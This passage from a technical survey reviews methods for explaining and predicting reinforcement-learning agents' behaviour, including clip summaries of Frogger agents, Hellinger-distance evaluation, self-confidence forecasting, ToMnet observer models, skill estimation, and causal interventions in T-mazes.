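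Sequeira and Gervasio compared the two ratings with the level each agent had actually reached and the number of lives it had lost per game. They rescaled the ratings and the true figures to run from 0 to 1, described each set by a bell curve, and calculated the *Hellinger distance* between the curves. This distance is 0 if the curves are identical and close to 1 if they barely overlap. The results for the two agents that could reach lilypads were as follows, with lower numbers meaning closer agreement:

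| Clips shown | Needs help, optimized | Needs help, high-vision | Advanced levels, optimized | Advanced levels, high-vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Minima | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Certain | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Uncertain | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Frequent | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Infrequent | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
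| Certain and uncertain | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| One of each | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Sequence | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Viewers judged most accurately whether an agent needed help when clips mixed moments when the agent was certain with moments when it was uncertain. The distances for these clips were 0.04 for the optimized agent and 0.20 for the high-vision agent, compared with 0.41 and 0.50 for clips showing only moments of certainty. Clips of only good moments hid the high-vision agent's fault, and clips of only bad moments made viewers underrate the optimized agent.

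Viewers, however, estimated the high-vision agent's chances of reaching advanced levels more accurately from clips of minima, uncertain moments or frequent moments than from any mixture. This agent's main problem was slowness, and a mixture that gives half its time to successes shows less of it. Viewers' answers about where the agent spent its time fit this explanation. These were close to the truth with clips of uncertain moments and far off with clips of maxima, because the agent spent most of its time on the road and the maxima were elsewhere.

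The pattern changes again if the question is only how the three agents compare with one another. Sequeira and Gervasio measured this separately, on another scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect. Clips of certain moments alone scored 0.02 for showing which agents needed more help, clips of maxima scored 0.03, and clips of minima scored 0.53. Clips of frequent moments did worst on this, at 0.73, although they conveyed the agents' relative levels perfectly, at 0.00. So clips of an agent at its best may be good enough for choosing between agents, as they were for Pac-Man, but still leave people with the wrong idea of what a particular agent needs.

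Viewers were least confident with the summary that included a clip of every type, and they did poorly with it on the relative comparisons. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people, and that the many clips of rare or uncertain situations made the agents look worse than they were.

Small differences between these scores are weak evidence, because only 36 to 50 people saw each kind of summary, there are dozens of comparisons, and the distances were published without error bars. The difference between good-only clips and mixed clips is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 0.04 and 0.14 may not be.

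The answers about practice are harder to interpret, because the figures they were scored against are questionable. Sequeira and Gervasio measured how much practice an agent needed in each region by how often it died there, but left out lives lost to the move limit. This excludes 70% of the high-vision agent's lost lives, including those that best reflect its fault. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so viewers who said it needed practice there were counted as wrong, even though Sequeira and Gervasio themselves describe jumping onto logs as its greatest difficulty.

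### The fear-water agent and the distances of 0.99

For the fear-water agent, the distances on both ratings were 0.99 with every kind of summary except one, which scored 0.98 on the need for help. The measure would have produced nearly the same numbers if viewers had judged this agent perfectly, so the distances are not evidence that they misjudged it almost completely.

The Hellinger distance H between two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ is given by

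H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The exponential term compares the means, and the square root compares the spreads. Suppose viewers are exactly right on average, so μ₁ = μ₂ and the exponential term is 1. The distance H then depends only on the ratio of the spreads. It is 0.32 if the true figures vary half as much as the viewers' answers, 0.75 if they vary a tenth as much, and 0.93 if they vary a hundredth as much. H approaches 1 as the spread of the true figures goes to zero.

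The fear-water agent's true figures did not vary between games. It never got past level 1, and it must have lost all three lives in every game, since it lost 6,000 lives in 2,000 games. Any disagreement among viewers therefore pushes the distance to its maximum, whatever their average. The published values are 0.99 rather than 1, probably because the calculation used a tiny number in place of zero.

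A more basic problem is that the spread of the ratings reflects how much viewers disagreed with one another, while the spread of the true figures reflects how much the agent's results varied from game to game. Even if viewers are accurate, the two spreads need not match. This may also have somewhat inflated the high-vision agent's distances, because its level varied less than the optimized agent's.

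The comparison between agents is more informative here, because it uses only averages. On the need for help, seven of the 11 kinds of summary scored 0.06 or better, which would be unlikely if viewers were wrong about one of the three agents almost every time. Sequeira and Gervasio name the fear-water agent as a main source of error only for the clips of minima and of frequent moments. Those failures look real. The clips of minima, for instance, made all three agents look similarly bad.

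Sequeira and Gervasio also found that the choice of clips affected the ratings of this agent much less than those of the other two. They suggest that its behaviour was so limited that every kind of summary showed much the same thing. That is plausible, and it would apply to many narrowly trained agents, such as one that always follows the same route.

### Summaries of more than one agent

The agents in these studies differed a lot. Choosing between two fairly good agents is harder, because a program that picks clips for each agent separately may show both of them doing the same sensible thing. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) look for disagreements instead. Their program lets one agent play and checks at every state what the other would do. When the second agent would act differently, the program lets it take over for a few moves, records both continuations, and then returns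 to the first agent's game. It ranks the disagreements by the difference in value between the two final states, using both agents' estimates, and then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

Seventy-four people compared three Frogger agents that averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Each person saw either disagreement clips or ordinary HIGHLIGHTS clips and picked the better agent of each pair. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled, and several concluded that the best agent was indecisive because its summary happened to include one clip of the frog leaping between logs. Those who saw disagreement clips did significantly better on all three pairs.

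A second study, in which 45 people judged the driving styles of cars on a simulated motorway, had mixed results. One car was rewarded for keeping its distance from others, and another for driving fast on the right. Disagreement clips did better in one comparison, but mostly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the first car happened to show it in the same lane. In a different comparison, disagreement clips tended to do worse because they showed one car speeding along an empty lane, which made it look less careful about distance than it was. Each summary had only five clips, so a single coincidence could easily change what people believed about a car.

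Disagreement clips also cover different states from the other clips. The second agent takes over in a state that the first agent reached. This state can be off-policy for the second agent, meaning that it might never reach it in its own games, so viewers may see behaviour that no recording of those games would contain. The second agent can still only take over in states that the first agent reaches.

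When agents work as a team, summarising each one separately can also mislead people about what the team usually does. Suppose two robots can each go first to a fire or to an injured person. In 40% of episodes only robot 1 goes to the fire first, in another 40% only robot 2 does, and in the remaining 20% both do. Each robot goes to the fire first in 60% of episodes, so separate summaries of their most common behaviour would show both going to the fire first, which is the least common of the three outcomes.

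*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) avoids this with a single diagram for the whole team. Each point is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and arrows show which tasks had to come before others. Twenty people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and in what order tasks happened. They got an average of 4.25 out of 6 right with these diagrams and 3.1 with separate charts for each agent. But each diagram describes only one episode, and in the largest search-and-rescue setting 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. Participants saw only the most frequent plans, with an estimate of how likely each one was.

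### Predicting actions that the clips don't show

A viewer can rate an agent's overall skill without knowing what it would do in any particular situation. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed 147 people examples of an agent's actions and asked them to predict what it would do in nine states that were not among the examples.

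A viewer can predict an agent's action in a new state in at least two ways. One is imitation, where the viewer finds a similar example and copies the action. The other is to work out what the agent is trying to reach and how it would get there from the new state. Lage and colleagues made one set of examples suited to each method and used them in two settings. One was a grid of coloured squares, where the agent's reward depended on colour. The other was a simulator of HIV treatment with the medical names disguised, where the agent used six measurements to choose which of two drugs to give.

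In the treatment task, 78% of viewers described some form of imitation. They predicted 45% of actions correctly with examples suited to imitation and 33% with examples suited to inferring a goal, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the grid, the type of example made no difference, and viewers got 37% or 38% right, compared with 20% for guessing. How people reasoned seemed to matter more there. The 20 or so who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, and the 11 who described imitation got 27%. People chose their own method, so some of that difference may be due to other differences between the two groups.

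Programs that used the matching method on the same examples got between 67% and 100% of the test states right. The examples therefore contained enough information for much better predictions, and most of the viewers' errors came from how they interpreted the examples. Some people in the grid task thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions told them that only colour affected its choices.

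Even the best of these predictions relied on inferring a goal and assuming that the agent pursues it competently everywhere. That assumption held in the coloured grid because Lage and colleagues had calculated the best action for every square, but it may not hold for an agent that learned from a narrow range of experience. A viewer who watches the maze agent walk to the exit might reasonably expect it to do the same from the middle of the east passage, but most policies that would produce identical clips do something else there.

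### Reasons for an action

People who watch an agent rarely just describe its moves. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 43 people videos of agents at the beginning, middle and end of training. One agent was learning to clean up dirt without breaking furniture, and the other was learning to push an object to a target. The participants' 832 statements fell into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Hilpert and colleagues describe these themes as anthropomorphised. For example, some observers thought the agent learned by reasoning, although the cleaning agent used Q-learning, which adjusts stored value estimates after each move. The detailed questionnaire may have encouraged such explanations, but it did not supply their content.

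A written summary can make an agent's reasons seem clearer than they are. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a program turned 50 episodes of an agent's play into text, and a language model then summarised the agent's behaviour. The main test used agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. Of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent, and some said they liked it because it explained why the agent acted as it did.

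When people had to match a summary to footage of the right agent, however, those with text did not do significantly better or worse than those with video on any of the three questions. On the question about a short-sighted agent, the text made people significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Admoni and colleagues also compared the text with summaries by six researchers who had watched the agents. On average, the text covered 81% of the researchers' points, and the researchers agreed with 82% of the points in the text. This is good evidence that the text described the visible behaviour well, but weaker evidence that it gave the right reasons for it, because the researchers had seen only about two minutes of video per agent and had to guess at the reasons. The language model had only the captioned episodes. One summary included the claim that an agent frequently checked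 for walls, which none of the researchers accepted.

A clip of the fear-water agent shows a frog that crosses the road, stops short of the river and stays there until a car hits it. The agent may be unable to tell logs from water, it may see the logs but be unable to time the jump, or it may avoid the river because of the size of the penalty. The clip fits all three explanations equally well, but each would call for a different repair. Sequeira and Gervasio know that the penalty is responsible because they set it themselves.

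The fear-water agent's value estimates provide a clue that the clips do not. Every local maximum in the other two agents' estimates was a state with a lilypad directly ahead, but none of the fear-water agent's three maxima had one. The state it valued most had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen to one side, which suggests that it never learned in training to pursue lilypads. A tester needs access to the estimates and a list of the goals the agent should have to use this clue.

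Clips are direct evidence of what an agent does in the states it visits, and a well-chosen set can reveal habits and faults in those states that a success rate does not show. To find out what the fear-water agent would do on the river, someone would have to place the frog on a log and observe its behaviour.

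## Statistical models that predict an agent's successes and errors

A statistical model can give a probability that an agent will succeed at a task, take a certain action or make a certain kind of error, and a tester can compare that probability with what happens. People who watch clips of the agent also form expectations about it, but they rarely put numbers on them. Some statistical models run inside the agent and use its own estimates, while others are used by an outside observer who sees only the agent's behaviour.

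A common way to grade such predictions is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a model gives an agent an 80% chance of success in each of ten runs. If the agent succeeds eight times, the score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. If it succeeds only twice, the score is 0.52. The score measures how accurate the predictions are, not how capable the agent is, so a model that predicts certain failure for an agent that always fails gets a perfect 0.

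### Reading a deep network's own estimates

Sequeira and Gervasio's measures of interesting moments worked for agents that store their values in a table. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) adapted the idea to agents with deep networks in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At every step they calculate five numbers, which they call value, confidence, goal conduciveness, riskiness and incongruity.

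Value is the network's value estimate, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and goal conduciveness is how fast that estimate is rising or falling. Confidence is 1 minus twice the evenness of the action probabilities. An evenness of 0.68, for example, gives a confidence of −0.36. Unlike the older measure, confidence uses only the policy's current probabilities, so it shows present indecision. Riskiness is meant to compare the best action with the worst, but the agent in the experiment had no action values, so the experiment used the gap in probability between its two most likely actions, which mostly duplicates confidence.

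That agent commanded a small army in the video game StarCraft II and had to destroy an enemy headquarters. By capturing other buildings on the way, it could gain tanks or aircraft. In 1,000 runs on random scenarios it destroyed the headquarters 36% of the time, lost all its units 25% of the time and otherwise ran out of time. Sequeira and colleagues then sorted the runs into seven groups using only the five measures, without looking at the results. Four of the groups were as follows (marines and marauders are types of infantry):

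| What happened | Mean value | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marines captured aircraft, which destroyed the headquarters | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Marines attacked an undefended headquarters, or died attacking another building | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marauders attacked and failed | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders captured tanks, then wandered around | −0.71 | −0.37 |

The agent's low confidence with tanks suggests a specific weakness that the 36% figure does not show. But confidence does not measure the probability of success. Confidence was almost as high in the group where many marines died as in the group that won with aircraft, because an agent can choose decisively and be wrong. Sequeira and colleagues also did not use the measures to predict new runs, so the groups only describe past play.

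Incongruity comes closest to checking a prediction. It is r + γV(new state) − V(old state), which compares the agent's estimate before a move with the reward and the new estimate after it. When the maze agent moves west from the junction, its estimate goes from 0.73 to 0.81, and the incongruity is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.73, or about zero. If it pushes against a wall at the junction instead, it stays where it is, and the incongruity is 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.73, or about −0.07. This small error recurs with every push, so if the agent keeps pushing, the discounted total approaches −0.73, a shortfall equal to the entire return that the agent predicted. The StarCraft agent's average incongruity was close to zero throughout, but its runs lasted 160 steps on average, so small errors could still have added up to large ones.

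### Forecasting a run by simulating it

An agent can forecast a whole run by simulating it many times in a model of its environment and counting how often the result is good enough. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested this on a simulated delivery robot. The robot crossed a 50-by-50 grid to one of three goals. Craters damaged it, and dust made its movements less predictable. It simulated a trip to each goal and chose the goal with the highest confidence of a good outcome.

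A forecast made before departure can go out of date, so Conlon and colleagues added a check called the *surprise index*. This is the total probability the model gave to events less likely than the one the robot observed. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will see no craters with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.08 and three with probability 0.02. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. Whenever the index fell below 0.05, the robot reran its simulations from its current position and could change its goal.

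The robot attempted 100 deliveries under each set of conditions. When the obstacles did not move, it made significantly more deliveries with a forecast than with a random choice of goal, and adding the surprise check made no difference. When the researchers moved the obstacles ten steps into each trip, it made significantly more deliveries with the surprise check than with the forecast alone or a random choice. In another experiment, the robot's confidence fell after obstacles appeared and rose after they vanished.

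The forecasts were good enough for choosing between goals and tracking changes in difficulty. Conlon and colleagues measured deliveries but did not check whether trips with a forecast 80% chance of success succeeded 80% of the time.

### The five factors of machine self-confidence

A forecast of success can be low because the task is hard or because the agent plans badly, and a single number does not distinguish the two. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides an agent's self-assessment into five factors. Its example is a truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it.

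*Outcome assessment* compares simulated runs with a standard that a person sets, such as a total reward of at least zero. Let U be the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, counting zero for runs that fall short, and let L be the average shortfall, counting zero for the others. The simplest version of the score is

(U − L) / (U + L)

which runs from −1 to 1. If half the runs end at +25 and half at −5, then U is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the score is 0.67. But a truck that ends at +90 in a tenth of its runs and at −2 in the rest has U = 9 and L = 1.8, which also gives 0.67, although it falls short nine times out of ten. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, an alternative version uses only the probabilities, and a success rate p then gives a score of 2p − 1.

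*Solver quality* measures how well the agent plans. It compares the rewards from the agent's planner with those from a slower planner that the designers trust, on a scale from 0 (much worse) through 1 (equal) to 2 (much better). The trusted planner may be too slow to run on every new task, so a neural network trained on 341 random road networks predicts the rewards that planner would have received.

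In one comparison, Israelsen and colleagues ran the planners directly. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as a trusted planner that looked nine ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and planners that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead did much worse. A planner that looked only one move ahead did fairly well there, scoring 0.83, possibly because looking a few moves ahead made the truck hesitate and waste time.

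The other three factors are less developed. *Model validity* is how well the agent's model of the world fits what it has recorded. The truck cannot check this before its first trip on a new map. *Alignment with user intent* is whether the agent's version of the task captures what the user wants, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for detecting whether it leaves something out. *Past experience* covers information from earlier or similar tasks, for example that the gang has started giving up chases to save fuel.

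The factors depend on one another. When the researchers stopped a planner before it had finished, outcome assessment fell to −1 on a map that a finished plan could handle. The score was accurate for that truck, but someone who saw only this number might have blamed the map. In a related experiment, 255 people decided whether to authorise each delivery. Those who saw both outcome assessment and solver quality completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups, so the two reports contained useful information about the truck's chances of success.

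### When the self-model is as narrow as the policy

Israelsen and colleagues concede that the data behind these scores come largely from the agent's own version of the task and may be untrustworthy from the start. They recommend checking forecasts against real outcomes with the Brier score, which gets worse if the gang catches the truck more often than the simulations predict.

The delivery robot's forecasts came from a simulator that copied the real environment and its rules of movement, an advantage that a real agent may lack. Only the simulator's map could be wrong. Conlon and colleagues trained the robot's policies with no obstacles, but the simulator could still predict that such a policy would drive into craters. If the robot had learned its model from the same empty ground, the model would have contained no craters and would probably have predicted a safe trip. The experiment is good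 evidence that an accurate model can predict the failures of a narrowly trained policy, but it did not test a model learned from equally narrow training.

An average Brier score can hide this problem. Suppose the maze agent's model always predicts success with certainty, because all the grey-maze runs it learned from ended in success. In 90% of test episodes the maze is grey and the agent always gets out. In the other 10% the walls are blue and it gets out 20% of the time. The overall score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which looks excellent compared with the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. On blue mazes alone, the score is 0.8. A tester has to calculate the score separately for each kind of situation, which requires outcomes from the unfamiliar ones.

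The surprise check only partly helps. If the agent's model predicts wall colours, blue walls will trigger the check, but the agent then makes its new forecast with the same model. The delivery robot's second forecast was better than its first because the robot could add the new craters to a simulator that already had the right rules for craters. The maze agent has no experience of how it behaves between blue walls, so it would do better to hand the decision to a person than to simulate again. If its model leaves out colour, blue walls may never trigger the check. The agent's value estimates are no substitute, since they can be far too high in unfamiliar states, as a later section describes.

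### An observer trained on many agents

An outside observer can use experience of other agents, which the agent itself doesn't have. Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict what an unfamiliar agent would do. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute desires and beliefs to others.

ToMnet has three parts. One turns an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that represents its character. Another summarises the current episode so far. The last combines the two to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. ToMnet trains on short observations of many agents and learns both what they have in common and how to adjust quickly to an individual.

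The simplest experiment used agents that chose among five actions at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. An ideal observer would predict action a with probability

(nₐ + α) / (n + 5α)

where n is the number of actions observed, nₐ is how many of them were a, and α describes the population. A small α means that each agent nearly always repeats one favourite action. Suppose the observer has seen one move, to the north. With α = 0.01, the chance that the next move is also north is 1.01/1.05, or 96%. With α = 3, it is 4/16, or 25%. ToMnet learned to approximate this calculation for whatever population it trained on, and it predicted new agents from that population better than agents from others. An observer used to the first population would give 96% to an agent from the second, when the evidence supports only 25%.

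Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained ToMnet on 120 agents that had learned by deep reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 others. The agents moved around small mazes and earned the most reward by reaching a subgoal and then taking a preferred object. Some could not see the maze, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Without labels, ToMnet inferred each agent's type from its past episodes. It predicted that blind agents would go straight until they hit a wall, and that agents with sight and memory would explore and look for the subgoal. It also separated the sighted agents without memory into those that followed the wall on their right and those that followed the one on their left, a difference the researchers had not noticed.

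In another test, the objects sometimes swapped places while they were out of the agent's view. Although ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, it predicted that the agent would still head for the place where the agent had last seen its preferred object. ToMnet did so even when its training had included no swaps.

However, the 120 test agents differed from the training agents only in their random seeds. They shared the same network designs, learning algorithm and kind of maze. ToMnet relies on a new agent coming from a familiar population, and when it doesn't, ToMnet's predictions can be wrong even when it assigns them high probability. To be useful for the maze agent, an observer model would need data on many agents that were trained in one grey maze and then placed in other mazes. It could then learn how such agents typically fail, which no single agent could learn from its own successes.

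### Choosing a target and hitting it

A robot can miss a shot because it aimed at the wrong place or because its arm is imprecise. *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) uses where the shots land to estimate separately how well an agent chooses its target and how precisely it shoots, without knowing where it aimed.

They describe execution skill by σ, the typical size of the random error added to each shot, so a smaller σ means better execution. They describe decision skill by λ. If V(t) is the expected score from aiming at target t, given the agent's own σ, then the agent chooses t with a probability proportional to e^(λV(t)). With λ = 0 it picks targets at random, and with a very large λ it always picks the best. After a shot lands at x, Bayes' rule updates the probability of every combination of the two skills:

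P(σ, λ | x) ∝ P(σ, λ) × Σ P(t | σ, λ) P(x | t, σ)

The sum runs over all the targets the agent might have aimed at. A landing point counts in favour of a combination of skills if an agent with those skills would probably have aimed near it.

A dartboard with three strips shows why it can be hard to distinguish poor choices from poor throwing. The strips score 2, 10 and 2 points from left to right, and a dart that misses the board scores nothing. A steady player always hits the strip she aims at but often chooses the wrong one. Her odds of choosing one strip over another double for every 8 extra points it scores, so she aims at the middle half the time and at each side a quarter of the time. A shaky player always aims at the strip that gives her the highest average score, which is the middle. She hits it half the time and otherwise lands one strip to the left or right with equal probability.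 Both players average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points, and both hit each strip with the same probability, so we can't tell them apart from any number of throws at this board.

Changing the scores does:

| Scores on the strips | Player | Left | Middle | Right | Off the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10, 2 | Steady | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 2, 10, 2 | Shaky | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 2, 50, 2 | Steady | 1.5% | 97% | 1.5% | 0% |
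| 2, 50, 2 | Shaky | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 10, 2, 2 | Steady | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 10, 2, 2 | Shaky | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

With 50 points in the middle, the gap between strips is 48, or six times 8, so the steady player is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to choose the middle as either side. The shaky player still misses it half the time. Each hit multiplies the odds in favour of the steady player by 0.97/0.5, so five hits in a row raise even odds to about 27 to 1. Moving the 10 to the left edge can identify the player with a single throw, because only the shaky player misses the board on the left and only the steady player hits the strip on the right.

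Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested their joint method on simulated players in three darts games. In two of the games, the scores changed at random before every throw, which supplies this kind of variation automatically. They compared the joint method with a simpler one that infers σ from the average score and assumes that the player always chooses the best target. The simpler method would mistake the steady player for a shaky one. In the one-dimensional game, it worked for players who always chose the best target but was still wrong about those who chose worst after 1,000 throws, while the joint method's average error for σ was close to zero.

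Decision skill was much harder to estimate. In one of the games with changing scores, which used a full-size dartboard (radius 170 mm), the estimates became very inaccurate once σ exceeded about 100 mm. With errors that large, most targets have similar expected scores, and where a dart lands is weak evidence of where the player aimed. A clumsy agent's record may therefore contain almost no information about how well it chooses. But this depends on the task. In the third game, where players throw at a standard board to bring a score of 201 down to exactly zero, σ made little difference to the final estimates of decision skill.

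The method also assumes that poor choices are random mistakes around the best target. Some of the simulated players deliberately aimed far from the best target while giving up only a set share of the points. The joint method did better than its rivals on these players, but on both full-size boards its estimates were clearly worse for them than for the other players. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also assume that the errors average out to zero and are the same for every target, that the skills stay constant, and that the agent's choices take its true precision into account. The last assumption fails if a robot that trained with a new arm now works with a worn one but still chooses targets that suited the new arm. The method would record this as a general weakness in choosing targets.

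### Blind spots and noise

An agent can also choose badly because it cannot tell two situations apart. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) calls this a blind spot and uses a Generative Error Model to distinguish it from noise. The remedy for a blind spot is a better sensor, while more practice may help with noise.

In the model, the agent sees the true situation with some features missing, assumes values for those features, and takes the action that would be best if its assumptions were correct. With probability η, the noise level, it takes a random action instead. The observer knows all the features and the best policy, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which features are missing and how large η is. This inference is possible because noise causes errors in every kind of situation, while a missing feature causes them only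 where that feature matters.

In one test, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid had to collect green objects and avoid red ones. It could not see colour and treated everything as green, and 10% of its actions were random. After 100 observed actions, the model gave a probability of 70% to the correct answer, that the agent was blind to colour but not to position. However, it overestimated the noise, rating 40%, the highest level it allowed, as the most likely. Including the noise parameter η was still useful, because when 30% of the agent's actions were random, a version that assumed almost no noise attributed many of them to additional blind spots.

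This method makes the strong assumption that the observer already knows which features could matter. If colour were missing from the observer's list of features, the model could account for the mistakes with red objects only as noise or as some other blind spot. Narrow training can also produce the same mistakes. An agent that can see colour but has only trained with green objects may have learned to ignore colour, and would then approach red objects just as the colour-blind agent does. A better sensor would help only the colour-blind agent. One way to tell the two agents apart is to train both with red objects, since only the agent that can see colour can learn to distinguish them from green ones.

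### Asking what an agent's actions do

The methods described so far for an outside observer use whatever behaviour the agent produces. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) lets the observer choose what to ask the agent. The goal is to describe each action in terms a user understands, by listing the conditions under which the agent can perform it and what changes afterwards.

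Suppose the maze has a locked door, and the observer doesn't know whether the action "open" requires a key. One candidate description includes the key as a condition and another doesn't. The algorithm looks for a starting state and a sequence of actions for which the two descriptions predict different results, such as standing at the door without a key and trying to open it. The agent runs the sequence in a simulator and reports how many steps it completed and what state it ended in. If the agent can't open the door, the algorithm discards the description without the key, along with every more detailed description built on it. The algorithm then moves to the next condition or effect, so it never has to list all possible descriptions.

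Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, analyse why the choice of query matters. If the agent always carries both a key and a lamp when it opens the door, a passive record cannot show which of them it needs, but a query in which it has only the lamp can. The paper shows that such queries are enough to recover a causal model of the agent's actions if the environment is deterministic, fully observable and unchanging. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) extended the approach to actions with random results, where the model must also include probabilities.

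These methods assume that the agent can run the requested actions in an accurate simulator and report the result correctly. If the simulator is a model the agent learned in one grey maze, its answers about other mazes have the same weakness as the agent's forecasts about itself. The methods also depend on the user's vocabulary. If the door opens only when the agent faces it, and the user has no term for which way the agent faces, the same query can get different answers, and no description in the user's terms will fit them all.

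Even a correct description of an agent's actions doesn't include its policy. The maze agent's moves work equally well in the east and west passages, so an observer could supply a sequence of moves that would take it to the exit from either one. The description doesn't show whether the agent would choose those moves itself.

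## Experiments that change the state or the game

A tester can put the maze agent in the east passage, or the fear-water agent's frog on a log, and watch what happens. Researchers call a deliberate change like this an *intervention*. Unlike observation alone, an intervention can separate things that always occur together in the agent's usual episodes, such as an exit and the green lamp above it.

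### Moving the pill

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right. A pill at one end gives a reward, and the episode finishes when the agent reaches either end. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in sand mazes with the pill on the left and grass mazes with the pill on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position.

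Agent A may have learned to go to the pill, or it may have learned to turn left on sand and right on grass. Both rules produce the same moves in every maze it trained on, so its success rate of about 99% in those mazes does not show which one it learned.

Déletang and colleagues picked one of these two mazes at random and then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end, leaving the floor alone. They estimated the following probabilities from 1,000 runs:

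| Behaviour | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes right when the pill happens to be on the right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Goes left when the tester sets the pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes right when the tester sets the pill on the right | 47.3% | 99.6% |

When they set the floor instead, agent A went to the end that had gone with that floor in training about 99% of the time. Agent B went there about half the time, as it should, since the pill was there half the time. (The published table appears to have the labels for grass and sand swapped.)

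The same maze gives agent A two very different figures because the floor has different odds in each case:

P(left | pill on left) = Σ P(left | floor, pill on left) × P(floor | pill on left)

P(left | do(pill on left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill on left) × P(floor)

Both sums run over the two kinds of floor, and "do" means the tester put the pill there. When someone only watches, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so only sand contributes to the sum. When the tester places the pill, half the floors are grass. An agent that ignored the pill would go left on 99.6% of sand floors and 1.3% of grass floors, which averages about 50%. Agent A's 53.6% is close to that, so the pill had little influence on where it went.

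If the tester moves the pill to the left in a grass maze, an agent that follows pills goes left with probability 0.996, and an agent that follows floors goes left with probability 0.013. By Bayes' rule, seeing the agent go left in one run multiplies the odds that it follows pills rather than floors by about 77.

The same method can show what an agent remembers. In another maze, a tile at the start of a wide corridor showed which end held the reward, and the agent could see only one tile around itself. An agent with no internal memory still chose correctly about 98% of the time. It walked along the left or right wall according to the tile, so its position recorded which tile it had seen. When Déletang and colleagues pushed it to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in 11% of runs with one kind of tile and less than 1% with the other. An agent with internal memory was right 99.6% of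 the time even after the push.

Interventions can also show where a limitation begins. One agent trained in a square room where the reward was always in the southern part. When the tester moved the reward, the agent collected it 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. Reporting only the average of 61% would hide how badly the agent does in the north.

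Interventions can reveal differences between agents even when both succeed. Two agents had to fetch a reward from behind a door, and a key lay in the same room. When the door was already open, the agent trained only with closed doors picked up the key 99.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the agent trained with both open and closed doors. Both agents nearly always got the reward.

These cases are easy because the researchers designed the mazes and knew what could mislead the agents. Déletang and colleagues say that coming up with the right hypothesis is the main difficulty. Moving the pill shows that something other than the pill guides agent A, but a tester still has to think of the floor as a possible cue. In a maze with hundreds of visible features, finding the right one could take many experiments.

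### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation as formulas

Witty and colleagues, whose three classes of state the first section introduced, give exact conditions for doing well on each class. Write v_π(s) for the return an agent with policy π actually gets from state s, v̂(s) for its own estimate of that return, and v*(s) for the best return that any policy could get. The agent is good at repetition if, for every on-policy state,

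|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ  and  v*(s) − v_π(s) < β

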